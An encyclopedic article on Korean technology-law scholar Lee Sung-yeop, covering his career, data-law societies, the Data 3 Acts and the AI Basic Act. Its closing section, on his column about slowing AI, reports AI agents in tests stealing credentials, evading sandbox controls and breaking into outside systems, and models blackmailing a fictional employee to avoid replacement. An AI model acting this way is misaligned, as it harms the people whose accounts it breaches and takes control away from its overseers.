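# Lee Sung-yeop: Career and Work of a Korean Technology Law Scholar

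## Who is Lee Sung-yeop, and what was his path to Korea University?

Lee Sung-yeop (이성엽) is a South Korean scholar of technology law and a professor at Korea University's Graduate School of Management of Technology in Seoul. He works on the law of data, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. Before joining the university in 2017, he was a civil servant at the Ministry of Information and Communication, which oversaw telecommunications and information technology in South Korea until 2008, and then worked at Kim & Chang, the country's largest law firm. He was the founding president of the Korea Data Law and Policy Association, a learned society established in January 2020.

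Lee still held the professorship in September 2026, when ETNews published *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), an opinion column on whether slowing AI development is necessary and feasible, with his photograph and title. English editions of Korean newspapers spell his name Lee Sung-yeop, Lee Seong-yeop, Seongyeop Lee and Seong-Yeop Lee, sometimes using two spellings in one article, and they tend to call his school the Graduate School of Technology Management. The name is common in Korea, so his university post is the surest way to identify him.

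### Education

Two short newspaper biographies outline Lee's career. The first appears in Choi's *The Korean Data Law and Policy Association to Hold the 1st Regular*, a May 2020 article announcing the association's opening conference. The second introduces a June 2024 interview with Lee, The Asia Business Daily's *30% of the 16 Trillion KRW Global LegalTech Market to Receive Investment*. The two follow the same order and use much the same words. They probably draw on a single CV, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would provide.

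Both list four places of study. Lee studied law at Korea University and then attended Seoul National University's Graduate School of Public Administration, which teaches policy and management and has many current and aspiring officials among its students. He also attended the University of Minnesota's law school and earned a doctorate in law from Seoul National University. His Korea University degree would have been an undergraduate one, since Korea opened American-style graduate law schools only in 2009.

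Neither Choi nor The Asia Business Daily gives dates for any of this. Neither biography names Lee's qualification from Minnesota, though foreign students at American law schools often take a one-year master's degree. It is also unclear which of his studies came before he entered government and which came during or after his service. The most regrettable gap is the subject of his doctoral thesis, which might show whether he came to data law as a student or only later, through practice.

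### The civil service and Kim & Chang

Lee entered government by passing the 35th Administrative Examination, a notoriously hard test that led directly to the fifth grade of the civil service. South Korea recruits civil servants by open competition, and most start at the ninth and lowest grade and rise mainly by seniority. Reaching the fifth grade that way would take about 25 years. Any citizen could sit the examination, with or without a degree, and passing was enough to be recruited. It was separate from the judicial examination, which then led to the bar.

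Choi dates Lee's pass to 1991, but The Asia Business Daily dates it to 1992. A candidate who passed late in one year would have started work the next, which could explain the difference, but this is a guess.

The Ministry of Information and Communication did not exist on either date. The government created it in 1994 out of the older Ministry of Communications. Lee may have started in the older ministry or transferred from another part of government. Neither biography gives his posts at the ministry, his rank or the year he left.

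The ministry regulated telephone and internet carriers, managed the radio spectrum and ran the postal service. It also led "informatisation", the state's drive to build fast networks and bring government and business online. In a June 2020 interview with Kim, in *The First Step from IT Powerhouse to AI Powerhouse*, Lee said the pursuit of informatisation in the 1990s had brought dramatic growth in network infrastructure, games, popular culture and web portals. He did not mention any role of his own.

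In February 2008 the government dissolved the ministry and divided its work. Telecommunications regulation went to a new Korea Communications Commission, which also absorbed the old broadcasting regulator and was renamed the Korea Media and Communications Commission in October 2025. Industrial policy for information technology passed to the Ministry of Knowledge Economy, then to a new science ministry in 2013, and in 2017 to the present Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology). Much of what Lee now writes about is the work of this successor to the ministry that once employed him. According to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the Ministry of Science and ICT's wish to legislate quickly and extend its regulation into AI helped shape South Korea's general AI law.

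The two biographies mention that Lee worked at Kim & Chang but give no details. Large Korean firms employ lawyers with Korean licences, lawyers with foreign ones, and former officials who advise clients on regulation, and Lee's training could have suited him to more than one of these roles. Choi and The Asia Business Daily mention no bar admission in any country, but their biographies are only two or three sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that he had none.

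### The move to the university in 2017

A school of technology management is not an obvious place for a legal scholar to work, particularly at a university with its own law school. The field studies how organisations choose, develop, finance and sell technology, and it draws mainly on engineering and business. According to Korea University, an industrial engineer whose interests include supply chains and revenue management was the school's head professor and vice dean from October 2009 to July 2015. The same engineer has headed the university's department of intellectual property since March 2015, so engineering and law already overlapped there before Lee arrived.

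The university has not published a reason for the appointment, but there is a plausible practical one. A telecommunications or data company cannot plan a product without knowing what the regulator will allow. For instance, a company that wants to analyse customer records has to know whether it must first get new consent from every customer, because that requirement may determine whether the product is worth building. Someone who had worked both in the ministry and at a law firm could teach future managers how such rules are made and how businesses deal with them.

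Choi describes Lee's work since 2017 as researching ICT law and policy and training future scholars. Lee also seems to have started writing for general readers around the time of the move. In December 2021, The Asia Business Daily's *Data and Platforms, Vision of an ICT Innovation Nation* announced a collection of 99 columns and short papers that Lee, "an expert in ICT law and policy", had written over the previous five years.

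### The Data 3 Acts and the AI Basic Act

Two bodies of law recur throughout that writing. The older is the Data 3 Acts, amendments that the National Assembly passed in January 2020 and that took effect on 5 August that year. They changed the Personal Information Protection Act, the Network Act (which covers online services) and the Credit Information Act (which covers financial data).

The central idea is pseudonymised information, which is personal data altered so that it no longer identifies a person without additional information. A hospital might replace each patient's name with a code and store the list linking codes to names separately. Lee, who supported the amendments, explained the main changes to Kim. Companies could now use pseudonymised information without the consent of the people it described. They could also use ordinary personal information for a new purpose without fresh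 consent, if that purpose was reasonably related to the original one. Institutions could combine data sets they held separately.

One of Lee's examples was a company that collects pulse, exercise and sleep readings from wearable devices, pseudonymises details such as age, sex and weight, and uses the results to suggest suitable exercise programmes. His summary is a little broader than the statute, which allows pseudonymised information to be used without consent only for purposes such as statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. The law permits commercial research, but it does not give companies a general licence to use the data.

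Under the amendments, a company can also be fined up to 3% of its total sales for processing pseudonymised information to identify a particular person, Lee told Kim. Those who fail to protect the information against loss or leakage, or to keep the required records, may face criminal penalties.

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on promoting and regulating AI. It became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Park, who translates its name as the AI Framework Act, calls it the world's first "horizontal" AI law to come fully into force. A horizontal law applies one set of rules to AI across many sectors. Under a sectoral approach, the health regulator would handle medical AI and the financial regulator would handle credit scoring. The Korean drafters modeled the law on the European Union's AI Act but made theirs less strict.

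Its heaviest duties concern "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Businesses must also tell people when a product or service uses certain kinds of AI, and must label content made by generative AI. Other provisions cover the safety of the most powerful models and require some foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea.

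Park argues that the Ministry of Science and ICT used its implementing rules to change whom the Act protects, without amending the statute. The original design protected "affected persons", such as a job applicant whom an AI system screens. The rules shift the emphasis to "users", including the employer who bought the screening system. In Park's view, developers now owe protection to sophisticated companies that often have more control over how the system operates than the developers do.

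Members of the National Assembly have also proposed changes to the law, introducing nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Some would tighten it. One would let the state designate and manage models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety, and another would require businesses to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. A third would extend the high-impact category from hiring to managing existing workers, including allocating their tasks. Other bills would lighten or clarify the labelling duty, for example by exempting simple edits such as colour correction. On 7 August, seven of the nine were with the responsible committee and two were still open for public notice.

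## Which societies and public bodies has he led or advised?

Lee was president of the Korea Data Law and Policy Association from its founding on 15 January 2020 until it elected a successor in September 2025. That month he was also president of the Korean Association for Information Law. Such learned societies hold conferences and make recommendations, but they cannot make or enforce rules. Much of Lee's work in them has been bringing scholars, company lawyers and government officials together to debate new legislation.

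### Founding the data law society

The National Assembly passed the Data 3 Acts on 9 January 2020, six days before the society was founded. The organisers must have begun planning well before the vote, which may be why *Seungwoo Son, Advisor at Yulchon LLC, Appointed as New President*, a September 2025 Asia Economy article, gives the founding year as 2019. January 2020 is the better date because Choi and Kim both gave it within six months of the founding.

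The founders wanted to prepare for a "data economy" and to give scholars and lawyers from neighbouring fields a base for joint research, according to Choi. The society was to study both the use and the protection of data. By June 2020 it had about 100 active members from law, economics, management, media and engineering, Kim reported. This mixture suited the subject, since whether someone could trace a pseudonymised record back to a patient is partly an engineering question, and what a company should pay for a set of such records is an economic one.

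At the first conference, on 29 May 2020 at Korea University, people who had recently finished doctorates were to present their thesis research, with an established scholar or researcher leading the discussion after each talk. Choi published the programme two days beforehand. The first session was on data law. Jeong Wonjun of the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government-funded research body, was to speak on data portability, the right to have an organisation send the data it holds about you to you or to another organisation. The other speaker, from the Korea Copyright Commission, had studied "boundary-creative works", presumably works barely original enough for copyright protection.

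The second session, on data policy, had one talk on why consumers resist AI and another on how big data creates value and what the public sector should contribute. Lee was to chair the closing discussion. The panel included specialists in media, economics and industrial security, and a lawyer from the firm Yulchon.

Portability was a timely topic because the Data 3 Acts had created a portability right for credit information, but South Korea did not yet have a general one. In *Digital Platform Government and MyData*, an April 2022 Asia Economy column that he signed as the society's president, Lee described the next step, a June 2021 amendment to the Electronic Government Act that let citizens request the administrative information public bodies hold about them. A government portal soon offered 95 types of this information from 26 institutions. The National Assembly added a general portability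 right to the Personal Information Protection Act in 2023. Reform was already under way when the society discussed it, so the conference is not evidence that the society caused these changes.

### Proposals on the Data 3 Acts

By the summer of 2020, the dispute over the Data 3 Acts had moved to the enforcement decrees, the detailed rules the government uses to implement a statute. The society planned a four-week series of articles on the subject with Asia Economy, the newspaper whose English edition is now The Asia Business Daily. Because of this collaboration, the newspaper is not a detached observer of the society, though it is the source for most of the society's later history.

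In *Asia Economy-Korea Data Law Policy Association Joint Project*, Jo opened the series on 18 June with two cases meant to show how the old law had frightened companies. In the first, prosecutors charged a pharmaceutical company that had collected patients' prescriptions and resident registration numbers in encrypted form to study how prescriptions changed over time. A court acquitted the company in early 2020, finding that two layers of encryption made it difficult to identify anyone and that the company had not intentionally done wrong, but the litigation had lasted six years.

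The second case concerned companies that had followed the government's 2016 guidelines on removing identifying details from personal data. In 2017 civic groups filed criminal complaints against four institutions and 20 companies, including Hyundai Motor, SK Telecom and Samsung Life Insurance. The complaints failed, but Jo argued that they had discouraged companies from building businesses on data.

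The draft decree for the Personal Information Protection Act seemed likely to prolong the uncertainty. It let a company reuse personal information without consent only if it met all four conditions, some of them vague, such as "substantial relevance" to the original purpose. After protests, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety postponed the decree and was expected to drop the word "all". Jo quoted lawyers, business associations, Lee and the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, but nobody from the groups that had filed the complaints.

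The series closed on 16 July with a roundtable of Lee, a business professor and two lawyers. As Asia Economy's *"Data Agency Is Inefficient," Critics Say* reported, the four proposed relaxing or supplementing rules that favoured protection over use, and wanted the government to help create a data market. Lee wanted the commission to set up expert committees to rule on doubtful cases, so that companies could rely on the rulings and precedents would accumulate, while Son Do-il, a lawyer at Yulchon, questioned whether a decree should spell out every detail.

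They also disagreed about the penalties. Lee had told Kim a month earlier that strong sanctions, including the fine of up to 3% of total sales, were the way to address fears about privacy. Lee Ji-eun of Kim & Chang thought them excessive. She thought the 3% should apply only to sales connected with the violation, and the criminal penalties should be lighter where nobody had obtained or used data maliciously. The business professor, Shin Min-su of Hanyang University, came closest to making the civic groups' case, saying that the government should give them a more detailed answer on privacy and consider what people get in return for their data.

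The group was cautious about a Data Agency, which politicians were then proposing as a single centre for data policy. Lee objected that nobody can separate financial data from financial policy, or health data from health policy, so an agency attached to one ministry would be inefficient. He would consider an agency under the Ministry of Science and ICT with the narrower job of building shared foundations for data use, but only after seeing how well the ministries and the commission cooperated. Shin wanted common standards for data from different sectors to come first. Asia Economy presented these views as the advice of four experts and reported no vote or formal resolution by the society.

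### Later forums

The society soon looked beyond personal data. In November 2021 it joined the Korea Intellectual Property Research Institute and a research centre at Chung-Ang University in planning a forum on the whole field of data law. Koo, in *"Activation of Intellectual Property Transactions" Korea Intellectual Property Research Institute to Hold*, listed eleven presentations, on topics including who has rights in data, how to trade it, cybersecurity and the handling of financial records. Jeong, who had been due to speak on portability at the first conference, was now to speak on "the paradox of consent regulation". The phrase usually means that people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them, so more requests may give them less control.

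Lee was to moderate the final discussion. Three of the five panellists were officials from the Ministry of Science and ICT, the Personal Information Protection Commission and the Fourth Industrial Revolution Committee, a presidential advisory body.

In early 2022 the society and the law firm Sejong held a webinar on two statutes that seemed to overlap considerably. Cha's *Concerns Over Duplicate Legislation in Data Laws* described the Data Industry Act as a general law concerned mainly with protecting data as an asset, and the Industrial Digital Transformation Act as a special law on creating and using industrial data. The Data Industry Act was due to take effect in April under the Ministry of Science and ICT, and the Industrial Digital Transformation Act in July under the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy.

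Critics at the webinar worried more about who would be in charge than about the wording of the two laws. Lee Seung-min, a law professor at Sungkyunkwan University, argued that how authority is arranged often matters more to whether regulation works than any individual statute. The head of a data exchange asked which law would prevail in a conflict, and how the National Data Policy Committee, which the prime minister leads, would relate to a separate committee under the trade ministry.

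Officials from both ministries denied there was a serious problem. The trade ministry's representative said the ministry had consulted other ministries on the text and that the two laws complemented each other. The science ministry's representative also saw no major difficulty, but added that the key would be how each ministry interpreted the law in disputes. That remark is close to a concession to the critics, since a company in a dispute could face two interpretations.

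Lee, who chaired the discussion, hoped the National Data Policy Committee would become the centre of cooperation between the two ministries and the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. He made this recommendation to the committee from outside, and Cha does not describe him as a member.

Lee also helped start a separate legal technology group. In a June 2024 interview, while still president of the society, he told the Law Times, a Korean legal newspaper, that "we" had formed the Legal Tech & AI Forum around scholars, lawyers and legal technology companies. Its first conference, on 28 June, was to end with a debate on how the legal profession and these companies could coexist. Lee was due to give a congratulatory speech, but the interview does not mention him holding any office in the forum.

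### The change of president

Lee was still leading the society in August 2025, when it announced a summer seminar on hacking and personal data leaks. Telecommunications companies had recently suffered a series of attacks. Asia Economy's *Legal Responses to Hacking and Data Breaches* lists four areas of law for discussion: the Network Act, the Personal Information Protection Act, civil law and administrative law. One breach can involve all four, because regulators may act against the company while its customers sue for damages. A professor of information security was to speak first, explaining how the attacks worked, followed by a law professor. Seungwoo Son, the society's vice president, was to moderate the panel.

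On 4 September 2025, two weeks after the seminar, the society elected Son as its second president. Lee, the first, had been president for more than five and a half years. Son had been on the panel for the first conference, as a professor of industrial security at Chung-Ang University, and he headed the Korea Intellectual Property Research Institute when it joined the 2021 forum. When elected, he was an adviser to Yulchon.

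Son told Asia Economy that he would reorganise the society's governance and activities and give it an academic and policy basis broad enough to cover AI. He also wanted to bring in more experts from universities, government, business and legal practice. Asia Economy's report on the election did not mention Lee, so it is unclear whether he kept a role in the society, such as honorary president or adviser.

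### The Korean Association for Information Law

Three weeks later, Lee was due to appear at a seminar on the AI Basic Act as president of the Korean Association for Information Law. Asia Economy's *Kim & Chang to Host Seminar on Subordinate Legislation* gives him that title but not the dates of his term.

The government had released draft rules under the Act on 8 September, and Lee planned the seminar for 25 September to examine them. His association organised it with Kim & Chang, his former employer, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute, a public body. Jeong, by then head of the institute's AI legislation team, was to give an overview. Two Kim & Chang lawyers would then cover the rules on high-impact AI and those on transparency, investigations and sanctions.

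Lee was also to moderate the panel, which included the science ministry's director-general for AI policy, executives from Google Korea and the Korean internet company Naver, a National Assembly researcher and several academics. Lee said he hoped the event would improve understanding between industry and policymakers, and a Kim & Chang lawyer called it a chance to help companies prepare to comply. Nobody on the programme represented job applicants, patients or others whom high-impact systems might harm. Their absence is relevant to Park's later criticism that the final rules moved the Act's protection away from such people and towards the businesses that use AI.

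Lee planned another event with Kim & Chang for 25 February 2026, a month after the Act took effect. According to Asia Economy's *AI and Information Security Regulations in Flux*, the firm was partnering with the information law association's Information Security Forum and Korea University's Center for Data and AI Law. A science ministry lawyer was to explain the Act's framework, and two Kim & Chang lawyers were to discuss how companies should respond to the Act and to recent changes in data protection and network law.

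Asia Economy identified Lee on this occasion only as a professor. He may still have been president of the association, but this is unclear from the article. He planned the seminar, which suggests some connection with the university's centre, but the newspaper did not call him the centre's director or a member.

### Government committees

The biographies of Lee in Choi and The Asia Business Daily mention no seat on a government committee, but they are too short to rule one out.

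Seats on public bodies carry different powers. Members of the Personal Information Protection Commission decide cases and can fine companies, whereas members of a ministry's advisory group comment on proposals, and the ministry can ignore their advice. Lee's known dealings with government since 2020 have been less formal than either role. As a panel chair, he could question the officials responsible for a law and make suggestions, as he did about the National Data Policy Committee in 2022, but the officials made the decisions.

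## What has he written, and what does he argue?

Much of Lee's writing for general readers is short and tied to current policy. The largest collection is *Digital Transformation and Law*, a book of 99 columns and papers on eight themes, published by Korea University Press in 2021. According to The Asia Business Daily, most of the book is about data, platforms and AI, and the rest covers broadcasting and telecommunications, new industries, financial innovation and governance. The newspaper said the pieces address legal, political and social issues on the way to a "rational balanced state", but it did not explain the phrase.

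Lee also edited *인공지능법 연구* ("Studies in AI Law"), a book by 31 contributors published in June 2026. The talks at its launch seminar on 16 June give a fair idea of what it covers. 박 (2026), in *한국정보통신법학회, '인공지능법 연구' 출판 기념 세미나 개최*, listed four. A lawyer from the firm Bae, Kim & Lee spoke about duties for high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act, and a National Assembly researcher spoke about the Act's transparency duties. The other two talks were on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, and physical AI, such as robots. 박 (2026), in *AI기본법부터 에이전틱·피지컬AI 법적 과제 논의장 열려*, reported that the speakers on agentic and physical AI warned of misuse, accidents and gaps in liability. If a warehouse robot injures someone, for instance, legal responsibility has to be divided between the company that built it, the company that trained its software and the warehouse that used it.

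A second book with a similar title, *인공지능의 법과 정책* ("The Law and Policy of AI"), followed three months later. It is a textbook by 34 authors, edited by Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University. Choi thanked three members of the editorial board by name, and Lee was not among them (방, 2026, *인공지능의 법과 정책...각계 전문가 34명 저술*). Lee did not write any of the first eight chapters. Later chapters cover data law, regulation and legal technology, all subjects he works on, but it is unclear whether he wrote any of them.

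The two editors' societies also have similar names. Choi heads 한국정보법학회, while in June 2026 Lee was president of 한국정보통신법학회, which adds the word for "communications". Asia Economy's English edition probably meant Lee's society when it referred to the Korean Association for Information Law.

### Data: permission first, punishment afterwards

In the June 2020 interview with Kim, shortly before the Data 3 Acts took effect, Lee said that data had become a resource for production and marketing, but that South Korea still treated it mainly as a threat to privacy. He argued that nobody bans cars for fear of accidents, and that the goal for data should likewise be safe use.

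As a first step, he proposed letting companies use pseudonymised information without asking the people it described. He mentioned wearable devices that record pulse, exercise and sleep, and combining health check-ups with genetic information to identify people vulnerable to certain diseases and offer them preventive advice. He also expected the change to help targeted marketing, since a company that knows a customer's interests can offer a suitable service.

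Lee's wearables example is harder to fit within the law than he made it sound, because he did not separate research from personal recommendations, and the exemption for pseudonymised information covers only the research. A company could remove the names from its readings and discover from these pseudonymised records that poor sleepers in their forties tend to keep up short morning workouts. But to recommend a morning workout to a particular customer, it has to look at that customer's own record. The new fines punish companies for tracing a pseudonymised record back to a person, so the company needs the customer's consent or some other legal basis, such as the rule allowing reuse for a reasonably related purpose.

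The second step was to punish abuse afterwards, through the 3% fine and the criminal penalties. Lee called this strong regulation by international standards, though the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already allowed fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for serious violations. A bigger difficulty is that people may never find out that a company has re-identified them on its own servers, whereas they may learn of a theft if their stolen details turn up online. A heavy fine deters little if the company does not expect to be caught.

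Lee's third step was for the government to issue clear guidelines that met companies' needs and to assure companies that following them removed the legal risk, an arrangement lawyers call a safe harbour. Companies had followed guidelines before and still faced legal action from civic groups, because government guidance does not protect anyone from liability. Lee also suggested that the government provide authoritative interpretations of unclear cases. The proposal addresses a real problem, since a small company can hardly plan around rules that even the regulator finds ambiguous. But it would give the officials who write the guidelines a great deal of power. If they approved a weak method of pseudonymisation, a person harmed by it might have no claim against the company that used it.

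Finally, Lee hoped for a grace period of six months to a year in which the government would suspend enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with his second step. Under his scheme, the threat of punishment replaces people's chance to refuse in advance, so during the grace period they would have neither. A narrower version that spared companies that made honest mistakes but still punished deliberate re-identification would have avoided this problem, but Lee did not say which version he meant.

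He supported the argument by comparing South Korea with the United States, Europe and Japan. American companies, he said, had built businesses on personal information under broad or after-the-fact consent, with compensation claims and criminal penalties if something went wrong. Europe's GDPR was meant to protect data but also to let it move freely across a single market. He was most bothered by Japan, which had once been behind South Korea in information technology but had since loosened its rules, set up a data protection commission in January 2016 and introduced "anonymised processed information". Lee blamed Korean privacy regulation for the country's slow progress in big data and AI.

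The comparison with Japan is weaker than it looks, because Japan's category covers data altered so that nobody can restore the original personal information, a stricter standard than pseudonymisation. Japan did not introduce a separate category for pseudonymised data until 2022. Lee also offered Kim no evidence that privacy law, rather than a shortage of investment or engineers, had held Korean AI back.

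### The objections, and the SK Telecom case

Lee presents civic groups mainly as an obstacle. He complained that their opinions had pushed the enforcement decrees back towards protection, against the purpose of the Acts. The groups based their case on the right to control information about oneself, which South Korea's Constitutional Court recognises as a basic right. A pseudonymised record is still about a real person, and someone with enough other data may work out who it is. For example, a record with a birth year, a neighbourhood and the dates of three hospital visits may fit only one patient. The groups also objected that "scientific research" in the amended law included commercial research, so companies could profit from people's records without asking them.

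Lee answered the risk of re-identification by pointing to the fine. The fine does not address the objection about consent, because a patient may not want a company to study her medical history even if it never learns her name. Lee's car analogy also fails to address consent. Drivers choose to drive and benefit from the journey, whereas people in a pseudonymised data set may have had no choice and may get nothing in return.

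Civic groups later backed a lawsuit on whether people can at least opt out. Subscribers to SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, asked it to stop pseudonymising their information, citing a general right in the Personal Information Protection Act to have an organisation stop processing one's data. The company refused, and they sued in 2021. The Seoul Central District Court found for them in January 2023 and the Seoul High Court agreed that December, but the Supreme Court overturned the decision in July 2025. It held that pseudonymisation reduces the risk of identifying someone and is not the kind of processing that right covers.

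The Supreme Court's reading suits Lee's scheme, because companies could not count on complete data sets if any customer could withdraw. It also makes people more dependent on the penalties, because they cannot refuse before pseudonymisation and cannot use this route to refuse after a company announces it.

Lee had raised his doubts about a single Data Agency in the June 2020 interview, a month before the roundtable. He pointed out that the Financial Services Commission, the Ministry of Health and Welfare, and the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport each handled the data in their own fields.

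### Legal technology

By June 2024 Lee was applying a similar argument to the legal profession. He told the Law Times, in the interview that The Asia Business Daily republished, that generative AI could already do some of a lawyer's work, including searching for cases and drafting documents. He compared it with printing, which spread legal theories, and the internet, which made legal information widely available. He expected AI to make lawyers more productive and give ordinary people better access to the courts, and he thought it was a mistake to see the change only as a loss of jobs.

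Lee thought South Korea was still at the "beginner stage" in legal technology. He cited a market research firm's count of 7,486 legal technology companies worldwide, with total investment of about 16 trillion won. Nine were unicorns (private companies worth at least a billion dollars), including six American companies and one Japanese company. Two other Japanese companies had listed on the stock market. Lee credited governments in the United States, Germany and Japan with supporting the industry and wanted South Korea to study how they had changed their rules.

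In one of the conference talks Lee previewed, the speaker put much of the blame on the Korean Bar Association, whose disciplinary proceedings and lawsuits had discouraged companies from offering services. The speaker wanted legislators to define what legal technology companies may do and to protect consumers within those limits. The bar's caution is defensible, because a client who receives a confident but wrong answer about a filing deadline may lose the right to sue and is unlikely to spot the mistake. In his interview, Lee said more about access than about who should pay for such errors.

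### Statements on the AI Basic Act

In the same interview, Lee gave his clearest statement of what a Korean AI law should do. South Korea had promoted its AI industry through policy and left regulation to "soft norms" such as ethical principles and guidelines. Lee said the industry now needed support in law quickly because it was losing ground. He said the same legislation should include "minimum regulation", meaning reliability and safety measures for high-risk AI and duties to notify people about generative AI. The AI Basic Act, which became law seven months after the interview, has much the same structure.

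Yang Seung-yeop, a researcher at the state-funded Korea Labor Institute, made a strong case against that balance in September 2025. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes two models of AI law, a European one built around basic rights and an American one built around industry. The Korean Act mixed them but leaned towards industry. Yang found nothing in it on social security, whereas the EU's AI Act and the American executive order on AI, since repealed, had at least some provisions. Yang wanted the government to use the implementing rules to fill the gap and to add representatives of the different groups in the social security system to the national AI committee.

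The criticism is partly overstated, because the Act's list of high-impact uses includes decisions by public bodies on who qualifies for public services, which would seem to cover at least some welfare claims. Yang's broader point is still a valid objection to Lee's formula. A company paying for a safety assessment and a disabled applicant whose benefits an AI system has cut off will have different views of what counts as "minimum" regulation, and Lee did not explain how to weigh one against the other.

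Other critics think South Korea regulates AI too little overall. Jeon Chang-bae heads an international AI ethics association based in the country. In December 2026, he told the Korean news site Pressian that South Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China does. He called for a "control tower", a central body to take charge of safety.

Lee's statements since the Act took effect have been more general. Announcing the launch of *인공지능법 연구* on 9 June 2026, he said South Korea had begun in earnest to answer the question of how to govern AI, but that agentic and physical AI were constantly testing the imagination of its legal system. At the seminar a week later, he said he hoped the discussion would help AI law settle in and develop. In these remarks for a book launch, he acknowledges that the technology may have outpaced the Act, but he does not say whether he would add new duties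 or leave the Act alone for a few years.

Legislators made more specific proposals. On 25 June, nine days after the seminar, Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues introduced the bill that would make businesses limit an AI agent's authority in advance. It would also require them to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when an agent connects to outside systems, according to 안. A bill of 26 June, which resembles Lee's argument on data, would write into the Act the principle that developers may use training data that is not personal information. A third bill, from July, would require public bodies to review security before using AI and to control which systems it can reach.

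### The column on slowing AI

In his ETNews column of 27 September 2026, Lee discussed whether to slow AI development. He was responding to "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had published on 12 September. Lee reported two of Amodei's reasons for slowing down: AI was starting to speed up AI research itself, a process called recursive self-improvement, and AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack or had tried to get around the systems evaluating them.

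The column describes three incidents. In May 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test stole the login details of users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They entered the users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in outside systems. In July, several agents evaded the controls on their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's own systems. The third was a simulation that Anthropic published in June 2025. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude, blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being replaced, or leaked sensitive information.

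The first two are better evidence for Amodei's case because the agents reached real systems and real people's accounts. The simulation showed that models would choose harmful actions in a situation researchers had constructed to test them. That is a reason for concern, but it is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

Lee then turned to what AI can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 99.9% at its best setting on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. It was also far ahead of earlier models in difficult mathematics, software development, scientific research and cybersecurity. Lee stressed that it could plan how to reach a complex goal and work towards it for a long time, using websites and software directly. For this reason, he wrote, people regard it as effectively the start of the era of artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities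 of a human, though he did not say who these people were. The two halves of his evidence are connected because an agent that evades its controls becomes more dangerous as it gets better at finding weaknesses in software.

Lee placed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Amodei's side. All three expressed sympathy the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed or doubted a coordinated slowdown. Microsoft instead proposed a code of conduct under which AI must obey human commands to correct it or shut it down. The split matters to whether a slowdown is feasible, the second question in the column's title. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry.

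The Korean government had already rejected a slowdown for itself. On 16 September Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, wrote that South Korea could not risk one, as iNews24 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*. Bae argued that slowing down means something quite different for a country that is catching up and has to create new markets than for one in the lead, and that falling behind would also affect the economy and national security. He instead proposed "speed responsibility", in which research and industry would accelerate while the country built brakes that work.

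Bae's distinction is sound, but it addresses only part of Amodei's case. Amodei was writing about the frontier, and Bae said South Korea had not reached it. A slowdown among the leading American companies would give Korean developers time to catch up, so Bae could have supported a slowdown in the United States while opposing one in South Korea.

At a seminar on 1 October, four days after Lee's column appeared, the National AI Strategy Committee took much the same position as Bae. According to *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (박, 2026), the committee wanted South Korea to develop its own frontier models, so as to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and to improve verification and control even faster. Amodei wanted to slow development to give safety measures time to catch up. The committee's plan assumes that they can catch up without the extra time, which depends on whether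 more money and staff can make safety research keep pace with the models.
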